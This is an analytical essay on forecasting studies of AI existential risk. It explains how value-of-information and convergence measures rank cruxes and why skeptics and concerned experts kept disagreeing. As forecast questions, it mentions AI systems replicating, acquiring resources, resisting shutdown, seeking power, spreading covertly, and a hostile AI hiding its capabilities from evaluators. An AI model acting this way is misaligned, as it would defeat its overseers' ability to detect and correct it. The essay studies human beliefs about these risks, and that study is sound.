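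Even within one person's forecasts, the log scale gives more weight to unlikely cruxes with large effects. Suppose the forecaster at 0.1% considers another crux, with a 50% chance of happening, that would move the estimate to 0.118% or 0.082%. The expected update is 0.018 percentage points, the same as for the crux in the table, but POM is only 0.2%, about a ninth as much. That weighting is reasonable if a tenfold rise would change how the person thinks about AI and a rise of about a fifth would not. It also makes the result depend on small differences in probability that few people can detect by introspection. In the table's right-hand column, the "yes" answer supplies 97% of the VOI, so if the forecaster gave the crux 0.5% instead of 1%, VOI would fall by about half.

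McCaslin and colleagues report the ratio of the new estimate to the old as "relative risk". This ratio does not account for the crux's probability. Conservation limits it to 1/P(C), so a crux with a 35% chance can multiply an estimate by at most 2.9, and one with a 1% chance by at most 100. Ranking cruxes by this ratio will tend to put unlikely events at the top.

Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a "red flag" if it would raise an estimate a great deal, however unlikely the event is, and a "green flag" if it would lower the estimate. One red flag for the skeptics was a pair of disasters by 2030. In the first, AI would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and a disaster ten times as large would follow within three years. If both happened, the median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median skeptic gave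 the disasters only about a 0.2% chance, so the crux scored low on value of information (VOI).

Skyrms's measure of resilience also leaves out how likely each change is, but it uses percentage points, so over the cruxes in the table the estimate of 0.1% has a resilience of 0.991 and the estimate of 20% only 0.92. When the estimate is tiny, a ratio makes a red flag easier to spot. Weighting by probability makes sense for deciding which questions deserve months of a forecasting team's time, because the team will almost certainly learn very little from an event that almost certainly won't happen. A list of red flags is more useful for deciding which events should trigger an alarm, since watching for an unlikely event can take little effort and missing it can do serious harm.

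### From one person to a group

The table's right-hand column shows the skeptics' medians for a crux about dangerous AI capabilities. The crux is whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group will find by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics' median probability of a "yes" was 1%, and their median estimate of AI catastrophe after a "yes" was also 1%. But their median VOI on this crux was 0.0000008, about eighty times lower than the table's 0.00006, and their median POM was 0.9%.

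Both sets of figures can be right because Rosenberg and colleagues calculated VOI for each person and then took the median. The median crux probability and the median conditional forecast may come from different people, so a reader who puts a group's median probabilities into the formula may be combining answers that no single person gave. The median VOI and median POM may also come from different people.

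McCaslin and colleagues took the mean of their participants' POM scores instead. They acknowledge that a single extreme answer can dominate the mean, but argue that in a very small sample an outlier may represent a real faction in the wider population. That is possible, but a careless answer would look the same. With about ten people in a group, individual scores are more informative than either the median or the mean, because the median can hide a minority who would change their minds dramatically and the mean can make one person's view look like the group's.

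### Would two people move closer together?

A crux can be informative to both sides of an argument without reducing their disagreement. To measure how much a crux would reduce it, Rosenberg and colleagues defined the value of discrimination (VOD) as the disagreement between two people today minus the disagreement expected after the crux resolves. They call a crux convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if it is negative.

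To measure disagreement, they ask what each person would gain, in expected log score, by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right, and add the two gains. For estimates *a* and *b*,

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

which simplifies to the difference between the estimates times the difference between the logarithms of their odds. VOD is then

VOD = D(now) − [w × D(if C) + (1 − w) × D(if not C)]

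Dividing VOD by D(now) gives it as a percentage of its maximum, which it would reach if resolving the crux were certain to leave the two people in complete agreement. The weight *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. To calculate it, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product) and convert it back to a probability.

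The pair with the median percentage on the METR crux were a skeptic, "Blake", and a concerned expert, "Yael".

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the crux happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Probability of the crux | 15% | 31.5% | |

Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, or 0.460. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.285, which is a probability of 22.2%. Averaging odds this way is better than averaging probabilities because the results for "yes" and "no" always sum to 100%. The geometric means of the probabilities would be 21.7% for "yes" and 76.3% for "no", which sum to only 98%.

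The METR crux is convergent for this pair, but they move closer only if METR doesn't find the dangerous capabilities, in which case Yael's estimate falls toward Blake's. If METR does find them, Yael's estimate rises much further than Blake's and the two end up further apart.

Rosenberg and colleagues state that the expected gap after the crux resolves is 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. But weighting the gaps in the table gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5%. The 5.35% is correct on the log scale, where the disagreement falls from 0.493 to an expected 0.466. They seem to have applied that percentage to the 22.7-point gap, which is on a different scale. The gap is expected to narrow by about 1.0 points instead of the 1.2 they report. This error doesn't affect their conclusion that the crux would settle very little of the disagreement.

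All the predicted narrowing comes from Blake and Yael's disagreement about how likely the crux is. Neither of them gives it a 22.2% chance. With Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, or 22.7 points, the same as today, and on the log scale it rises very slightly. With Blake's probability of 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points, because Blake thinks Yael will probably see no alarming result and expects Yael's estimate to fall to 21.1% on average. Yael's forecasts are coherent, so Yael expects that estimate to stay at 22.9% on average.

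This is true of every convergent crux. If two coherent people give a crux the same probability, they can't expect its outcome to bring them closer on the ultimate question. Each person's later estimates, weighted by that shared probability, average out to their present estimate. The gap between them, counted as negative if they swap places, therefore averages out to today's gap, so its average size can't be smaller than today's. The log measure can't shrink on average either, because averaging two pairs of estimates never increases the divergence between them.

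Rosenberg and colleagues give an idealized example of a convergent crux. One person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Learning whether the growth happens would remove 99.3% of their disagreement in expectation. They differ so much today only because the first person gives the growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%.

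A crux is divergent when the likelier answer would move two people's estimates further apart. "Riley", a concerned expert at 30%, gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. Riley would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. "Claire", a skeptic at 0.0000001%, gave this a 1% chance and wouldn't change her estimate either way. The compromise probability is 4.8%, so the calculation gives most weight to the answer that raises Riley's estimate, and the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 32.9. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 33.1, apparently after mixing the same two scales.) By Riley's own probabilities the expected gap would stay at 30, so the divergence comes from averaging in Claire's view of the crux, just as the convergence came from averaging in Blake's.

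An appendix to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gives an alternative ranking of cruxes based on how much each camp expects the other to update. It recalculates VOI using one camp's conditional forecasts and the other camp's probabilities for the crux. On the METR crux, the skeptics' median VOI is about 120 times higher with the concerned group's probabilities, and the crux moves from eighth to second place in the skeptics' ranking. The concerned group thus expects the skeptics to update much more than the skeptics themselves expect. The concerned group's median VOI falls from 0.0032 to 0.0018 with the skeptics' probabilities, so the skeptics expect the concerned group to learn less than it expects to.

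The alternative figure is no longer mutual information, because one person's conditional forecasts don't average out to their present estimate when weighted by someone else's probability of the crux. It measures how large an update an outsider expects the forecaster to make, though the outsider may think that update is a mistake. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when the two rankings differ greatly, the camps could bet on which of them will be more surprised. Since the recalculation changes only the probability of the crux, they could bet on the crux itself and find out by 2030 who was right.

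## Did months of argument change forecasters' estimates of AI risk?

Before the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how far future events would move their estimates, it tried to move them by argument. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts spent June to October debating the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams, in another of the institute's posts, reverses those numbers. Williams is almost certainly right, because Hadshar's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

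The tournament had four stages, during which participants worked in teams and refined their forecasts and written reasons. Each team also summarized its members' arguments. The institute gave prizes for good explanations, but rewarding accuracy was harder because some questions would not resolve until 2100. For questions that ran past 2030, it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants gave their own forecasts, predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and were scored on how accurate those predictions were. This rewards people for knowing what others think but gives them no direct reason to change their own minds.

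The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people die within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's estimates during four months of discussion. Few minds changed even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, although participants could earn money for persuading others.

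### Explanations for the stalemate

The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people must agree if they start with the same beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the theorem's assumption of identical starting beliefs problematic. If the theorem is a guide, the tournament's participants started from different assumptions, doubted one another's reasoning, or failed to absorb what the others told them.

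Critics mostly suspected the last of these. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while discussing many other questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the experts might not do much better than random guessing. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on.

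Comments on the institute's announcement support the complaint about engagement. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details of the question by the time it came. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

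Among the AI experts whose reciprocal scores were in the top fifth, the median estimate of extinction risk was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. Perhaps they were less worried because they understood the other participants better. This is only weak evidence, because the group contained just five people and a person with typical views will also find it easier to predict what others think.

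Karger and colleagues propose a less flattering explanation. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because they did not expect to be embarrassed by feedback on their forecasts about 2100. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried others were. This is suggestive, but it concerns only one side of the dispute. Someone who sincerely expected AI to become dangerous only after 2030 would also make extreme forecasts for the long range alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later showed that short-range accuracy had no clear relationship to views on long-range risk, so neither side could appeal to a better record.

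### A second attempt with 22 people

The institute ran its adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, partly to test the critics' explanations. In this kind of study, opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom the researchers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved the concerned participants.

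This answered the complaint about weak experts, but it also made persuasion harder. The skeptics had already been through one long debate about AI risk and ended it with estimates below 1%. Anyone who had become alarmed during the first tournament would not have qualified for the second.

The skeptics also put in many more hours, a median of 80 against 31 for the concerned group. Before the study began, the researchers asked the skeptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The two groups argued on an online forum, where moderators occasionally stepped in when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one call with someone from the other side. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls, each an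 hour long, and asked the pair to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes.

In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers matched fairly well. Both said skeptics thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. Both also said the concerned group pointed to rapid progress and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

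The researchers' list of what the concerned group thought skeptics believed omits an important argument, made by several skeptics, that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The concerned group may therefore have described most of the skeptics' case accurately but given too little attention to one of its central points. The researchers also judged for themselves how closely the two groups' summaries matched. A stricter test would have mixed the summaries and asked skeptics to pick out those written by fellow skeptics.

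The difficulty of killing everyone, which skeptics often stressed, explains only part of the gap. The researchers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of the population within five years, which could leave billions of survivors. The median concerned participant gave this a 32% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director rejected the idea that participants had engaged too little. Karger said they had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. That estimate of 50 to 100 hours fits the skeptics better than the concerned group, whose median was 31 hours. Nobody in the study spent 1,000 hours, so we can't tell from it what would have happened if they had. (Karger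 also gives 6% and 1% as the 2022 tournament's figures for AI extinction, but they are its figures for extinction from any cause.)

### Who moved, and why

| | Skeptics, before | Skeptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

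The gap between the medians narrowed by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group showed no clear movement.

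Five points is several times the roughly one point that the study's best crux was likely to remove by 2030, but argument explains only part of the change. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six concerned participants who moved cited this growing attention. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of it, and one gave no reason.

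The effects of discussion and news are hard to separate, even in these accounts. The participant who went from 21% to 18% cited likely regulation in the United States and Europe, but attributed the change to "thinking a bit more deeply" about that regulation, which a conversation with a skeptic could have prompted. A comparison group that followed the same news without debating would have helped, but the study did not have one.

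Participant 21, the skeptic who raised an estimate after noticing that it was incoherent, needed no new argument about AI to do so.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

Everyone in the 2023 study had thought about AI risk before it began. Kestin and Soares surveyed a more varied audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard presenting the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

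About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Attendees also said how much they had heard about the subject before that day. One person had heard nothing, and the others answered as follows.

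| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups started with similar estimates, so room to rise can't explain why newcomers moved more. The last row is weak evidence that experts' estimates fell, because it covers only two people. Across the whole audience, though, estimates clearly moved less among people who knew more. A survey of this kind can't distinguish between resilience, where people learn little from hearing Soares's arguments again because they already know them, and entrenchment, where they have stopped listening.

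The change in the newcomers' estimates is hard to interpret too. The book's conclusion was in its title, so anyone who expected the talk to raise their estimate should, by conservation of expected evidence, have raised it already. The newcomers may have found the case stronger than they expected. They may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, though the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers gave the talk whose effect they were measuring.

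The survey also asked how confident people were in their estimates. Its highest option was "completely confident (firm, unchangeable view)", so the question is a crude measure of resilience. Confidence rose most among people who had heard only a little about the subject, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the increase as people updating their beliefs and gaining clarity. But most of these newcomers had just changed their estimates after an hour of discussion, so their confidence is probably a poor guide to how firm those estimates were.

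The format of a question can change the public's estimates even without an argument. A commenter on the institute's announcement of the tournament's results cited a survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts would probably be less affected, because most had already thought about the subject.

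### Argument and evidence

A philosophical argument about AI risk may contain no new facts about AI and only show that a conclusion follows from things the listener already believes. Someone who had already worked out every consequence of their beliefs would learn nothing from such an argument. Real people haven't done this, so an argument can change their minds, and how much it does so depends partly on how much of the reasoning they have already done. An event such as an AI system evading shutdown would give new information even to someone who had worked out every consequence of their beliefs.

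An estimate that holds firm against argument can still move with new evidence, and the tournament's superforecasters are an example. The experts' arguments had not moved them much, but 78 of them later answered a follow-up survey that asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, arrived by 2070. In the tournament, these 78 had given a median estimate of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100. In the survey, their median was 1%. The AI experts who answered went from 2% to 6%. The survey defined extinction a little differently, but that is unlikely to account for the superforecasters' fourfold increase.

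The 2023 skeptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates. They also started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. Someone who doubts that this observation applies to AI can follow every step of an argument built on it and still reject the conclusion, but could learn from watching what an AI system does.

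Evidence doesn't guarantee agreement either. Scientists sometimes run joint experiments with their critics, called adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit".

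Evidence has a practical advantage over arguments for studying how firmly people hold their estimates. A researcher can ask forecasters how a particular test result would change their estimates years before anyone runs the test. This works badly for arguments, because describing an argument in enough detail for someone to judge its effect usually requires making the argument.

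## How far did skeptics and concerned experts expect evidence to move them?

The participants and researchers in the 2023 adversarial collaboration came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, Rosenberg and colleagues turned about eleven of the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. Participants also spent about an hour on each of four questions with more detailed rules. All of the 37 questions are about events by 2030, except one about transformative growth by 2070.

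The table shows each camp's median answers to eight of the questions. POM (percent of maximum) is the share of forecasters' uncertainty about an AI catastrophe that they expect learning a question's answer to remove.

| Crux | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: estimate if yes / if no | Concerned: POM | Skeptics: chance of "yes" | Skeptics: estimate if yes / if no | Skeptics: POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
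| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.35% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 0.90% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% |
| The median superforecaster's risk estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 0.43% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0.00% |
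| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.01% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 0% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 0.45% |
| An AI sways a democratic election without human direction | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.09% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.10% | 0.03% |
| World output beats its record by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 26% / 19.8% | 8.93% | 2% | 0.50% / 0.10% | 0.02% |

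The conditional estimates in a row don't average out exactly to the camps' starting medians of 25% and 0.1%. Each figure may come from a different person, and only five to eight of the eleven concerned participants answered each quick question. Participants also changed their overall estimates during the study, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's notes on its data, so the same person may have started from different numbers on different cruxes.

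Medians can also understate how far individual forecasters expect to move. On the first question in the table, which METR or a similar organization would settle, the concerned group's two conditional medians are only about two points apart. Yet seven of its eleven members expected a "yes" to move their estimates by five points or more. Five would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 points. Two would lower theirs, one from 25% to 17% and the other, "Ume", from 60% to 3%. Ume thought an AI that openly displayed these abilities would probably be aligned, because a hostile AI capable enough to have them would be foolish to reveal them.

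### Whose opinions count as evidence

For each camp, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people who think as they do would change their minds. For the concerned group, those people were alignment researchers, and for the skeptics, they were superforecasters. The concerned group expected to learn only a little if superforecasters changed their minds, and most skeptics would ignore such a change among alignment researchers. A skeptic with the alias Gus wrote of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me."

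Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence than simply follow their peers. This is plausible, but it makes these cruxes less useful for finding out which evidence matters, because a skeptic who gives this answer hasn't said what evidence would persuade the other superforecasters. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters themselves, so they were partly predicting their own future opinions. The skeptics' result is also based on answers from only seven people.

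The rest of the two camps' top-five lists did not overlap either. After the crux about alignment researchers, the concerned group's best were war, the long and quick versions of the METR question, and a theoretical solution to alignment. The skeptics' other four were lethal technologies, election interference, developers shutting down an AI worth at least $10 million because it had sought power, and the creation of an international AI safety body with the United States and China as members.

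These lists fit the arguments each side had made. Skeptics had stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, so a technology that could do it would matter to them. Several concerned participants already assumed that a very capable AI could find a way, which may be why the median concerned participant expected to learn nothing from the same question. Skeptics also doubted that AI systems would seek power by default, and two of their top five cruxes were about real examples of AI systems doing so.

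### Six questions with a median value of zero

For six questions, the median value of information was zero in both camps. All six concern events by 2030:

- Economic growth in the United States averages at least 4% a year from 2023.
- The US government requires developers to test AI systems before deploying them.
- AI systems write, without human help, at least five review articles in reputable academic journals and five apps that reach Apple's top ten.
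- One US party's supporters are at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top political priority.
- Researchers publish four peer-reviewed examples, in different fields, of AI models pursuing "convergent instrumental subgoals". These are aims such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which would help with almost any larger goal.
- At least 40% of a panel of biologists, neuroscientists and other scientists agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such aims.

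The result for economic growth surprised Rosenberg and colleagues, because people often discuss growth as a sign of how powerful AI is becoming. Participants' brief notes suggest two reasons for the result. Many saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that the US economy had grown by about 4% a year in parts of the 1980s and 1990s. A repeat of the internet boom would meet the question's condition without providing much evidence about AI.

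Wording probably also explains the result for instrumental subgoals. Both camps thought the idea was important, and closely related questions, such as the METR one, scored much better. But Ume thought that four published examples would not be very difficult to produce, and Gus had already reviewed a paper claiming to have found one. If participants expected such examples in both safe and dangerous worlds, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1, even though the subject was relevant.

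The median can also be zero when half the group would change their estimates. Of the eight concerned participants who answered the growth question, four would have raised their estimates after a "yes" and four would not have changed theirs. The median is zero because the researchers use the lower of the two middle values when the number of answers is even.

### Each participant's best crux

People in the same group often differed on which question was most informative, so ranking questions by a group's median understates how much individuals expected to learn. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also identified each participant's most informative question. The median POM of these questions was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics, and the means were 11.0% and 16.5%.

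The researchers give hypothetical examples of such scores. A concerned participant who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 25% might give a crux a 20% chance of happening, and expect to fall to about 6% if it happened and rise to about 30% if it didn't. A skeptic at 1% might also give a crux a 20% chance, and expect to rise to 3.4% if it happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't.

By this measure, the typical skeptic expected one question to resolve a larger share of their uncertainty than the typical concerned participant did, although the skeptics had much less uncertainty to begin with. Both figures are probably too high, because many of the answers were ten-minute guesses, and taking each person's highest score from more than thirty tends to select scores inflated by mistakes.

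### The cruxes that would narrow or widen the gap

The METR question was the best shared crux. It was expected to remove 5.35% of the disagreement between Blake and Yael, the median pair, and the quick version of the same question was expected to remove 5.69%. One of these two versions was the best 2030 crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next question was best for only seven pairs, and it was about whether an AI would, without being asked, write and deploy software better than itself at writing AI software.

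Some pairs would converge much more than the median pair. "Flint", a skeptic who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1.1%, gave the METR question a 1% chance of a "yes", while Riley, the concerned expert who put the risk at 30%, gave it 55%. Learning the answer would remove an expected 23% of their disagreement, mostly because Riley's estimate would fall to 23.9% if evaluators did not find the dangerous capabilities. Other pairs would not converge at all, and a few would move further apart.

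The most divisive crux was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates, as Riley and Claire's forecasts illustrated. Learning the answer would increase the median pair's disagreement by an expected 10.33%. Like Claire, seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their estimates either way. The next most divisive crux, with an expected increase of 7.10%, was whether the US government would adopt at least four of twelve AI policies suggested by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Every concerned participant who answered would be less worried if it did, while the skeptics were split.

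### How much of the ranking is chance?

At most eleven people in each camp answered a given question, so one unusual participant could change a question's rank. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this with a bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the wider population. They repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated each question's median value of information for each draw. If one question beat another in nearly every draw, its lead probably didn't depend on who happened to take part.

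Few leads were that secure. For the concerned group, the question about economic growth by 2070 beat almost every other question in all the draws, and the question about alignment researchers did nearly as well. The order below these two varied much more. Fast gains in AI efficiency and progress in lethal technologies ranked near the bottom in the real data but did about as well as many other questions in the draws. The low rank of mandatory testing was more secure.

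The skeptics' ranking was less stable. Their top question, on whether superforecasters would change their minds, ranked above each of the others in about 75% of draws. The question about AI regulation, sixth on their list, ranked above the seventh in only about half. The order of the lowest-ranked questions was mostly noise.

The bootstrap draws every new group from the original participants, so it cannot account for skeptics or concerned experts whose views were missing from the study. The published bootstrap also covers only value of information, not which cruxes would bring the camps together. The METR question has some extra support on the second point, because participants answered two versions of it and both ranked near the top. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that a few cruxes stood out than it does for the order of the other thirty or so.

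### What would alarm the skeptics

The skeptics' scores were low because they thought all three red flags were very unlikely, which made their expected updates small. Their conditional forecasts show that they would still change their minds if the red flags appeared. Their median estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators found the dangerous capabilities in the METR question, and slightly more after the pair of escalating AI disasters. It would rise to 1% or 1.5% (the study gives both figures) if an AI swayed an election without human direction.

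The tenfold rise on the METR question compares group medians, and the median individual update was smaller, from 0.1% to 0.25%. Still, nine of the eleven skeptics would raise their estimates, two of them to 5%. Of those two, Gus started at 0.5% and "Kim" started at 0.02%, so Kim's estimate would rise 250-fold. Kim imagined an AI that spread in secret and wrote, "An AGI [artificial general intelligence] virus is an incredibly scary thing." Kim gave the finding only a 0.1% chance, but the possible update is so large that Kim's answers work out to a POM of about 12%.

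Even at 5%, Gus and Kim would be far below the concerned group's 25%. Other skeptics had reasons to expect a smaller change. "James" pointed out that the AI might have the three abilities only in a weak form, that having them would not make it harm anyone, and that people would probably strengthen their safeguards after the discovery.

The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded from the study that differences in information do not explain the disagreement, because if they did, people would have changed their beliefs more after so much exposure to new information and opposing views. His conclusion is reasonable for the information available in spring 2023, but the skeptics' red flags would be information that neither camp had then.

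The skeptics' green flags were events that would slow AI down. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, their median estimate would halve to 0.05%. An enforced international pause of at least six months would lower it only to 0.09%. Many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, so a delay would reassure them mainly by making a catastrophe before 2100 less likely.

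The concerned group's green flags were mostly advances in understanding AI. Their median estimate would fall to 2% if researchers found a theoretical solution to alignment, and to 8% if they built a capable language model that never described violence, whatever a user typed. The question about violence required a theoretical argument that the model would always behave this way, which would show that researchers understood such models much better. Several participants explained that they cared about this understanding and little about the violence itself.

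Seven of the ten skeptics who answered would lower their estimates at least slightly if alignment were solved. Rosenberg and colleagues write that a solution would not change the skeptics' predictions at all, which is true of the rounded medians but not of these individual estimates.

War between major powers was the concerned group's clearest red flag, raising their median estimate to 40%. The two escalating disasters also looked like a red flag when participants had ten minutes to think, with a median estimate of 37%. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%, which would make the disasters a green flag.

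### Why events by 2030 explain so little

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the 2030 cruxes account for so little of the disagreement. The simplest is that most of the century will still lie ahead in 2030. The results for the question about growth by 2070 partly support this explanation. Its POM for the concerned group was nearly four times that of their best 2030 crux, but for the skeptics it was close to zero.

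A longer wait would not necessarily bring agreement either, because participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. "Stella", a concerned participant, would lower their estimate to 1% if the growth happened and raise it to 19.8% if it didn't. The question counted only output from AI under human control, so Stella thought a "yes" would mean that people had learned to control extremely powerful systems.

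The skeptics' low initial estimates also keep their expected updates small in percentage points, because a low estimate can have only a limited chance of rising much. This doesn't explain why most of their POM scores were low, though, since POM adjusts for the initial estimate.

The study may have missed better questions, and Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, invite readers to suggest some. They doubt that any single question would settle much, arguing that if one existed, people would already disagree less. The arithmetic alone doesn't rule out such a question. In the idealized example about explosive growth, one event explained nearly all of a large disagreement because both people agreed on what it would mean. On the METR question, the two camps disagreed about both what a "yes" would mean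 and how likely it was.

Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. When asked to suppose that an AI resists shutdown, a concerned participant might imagine a system defying powerful governments, while a skeptic might imagine one that only technically meets the definition. If so, their reactions to the same real event could be more alike than their forecasts suggest. Participants also considered each crux separately, so the results don't show how far they would move if several surprising things happened together.

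### Closer agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period. They combined six outcomes. In three of them AI causes human extinction, through deliberate human misuse, by its own intention or by accident. In another, it causes the population to fall below half its 2023 level. In the last two, the typical country's average rating of life falls below 4 out of 10, because of human misuse or because of the AI itself. (The median country's rating in 2020–2022 was about 5.7.)

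| When at least one of the six outcomes happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The last row is 100% minus each camp's median probability that none of the outcomes happens, so the rows above don't add up to it exactly. The two camps' totals are close, but the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics expected most of it later.

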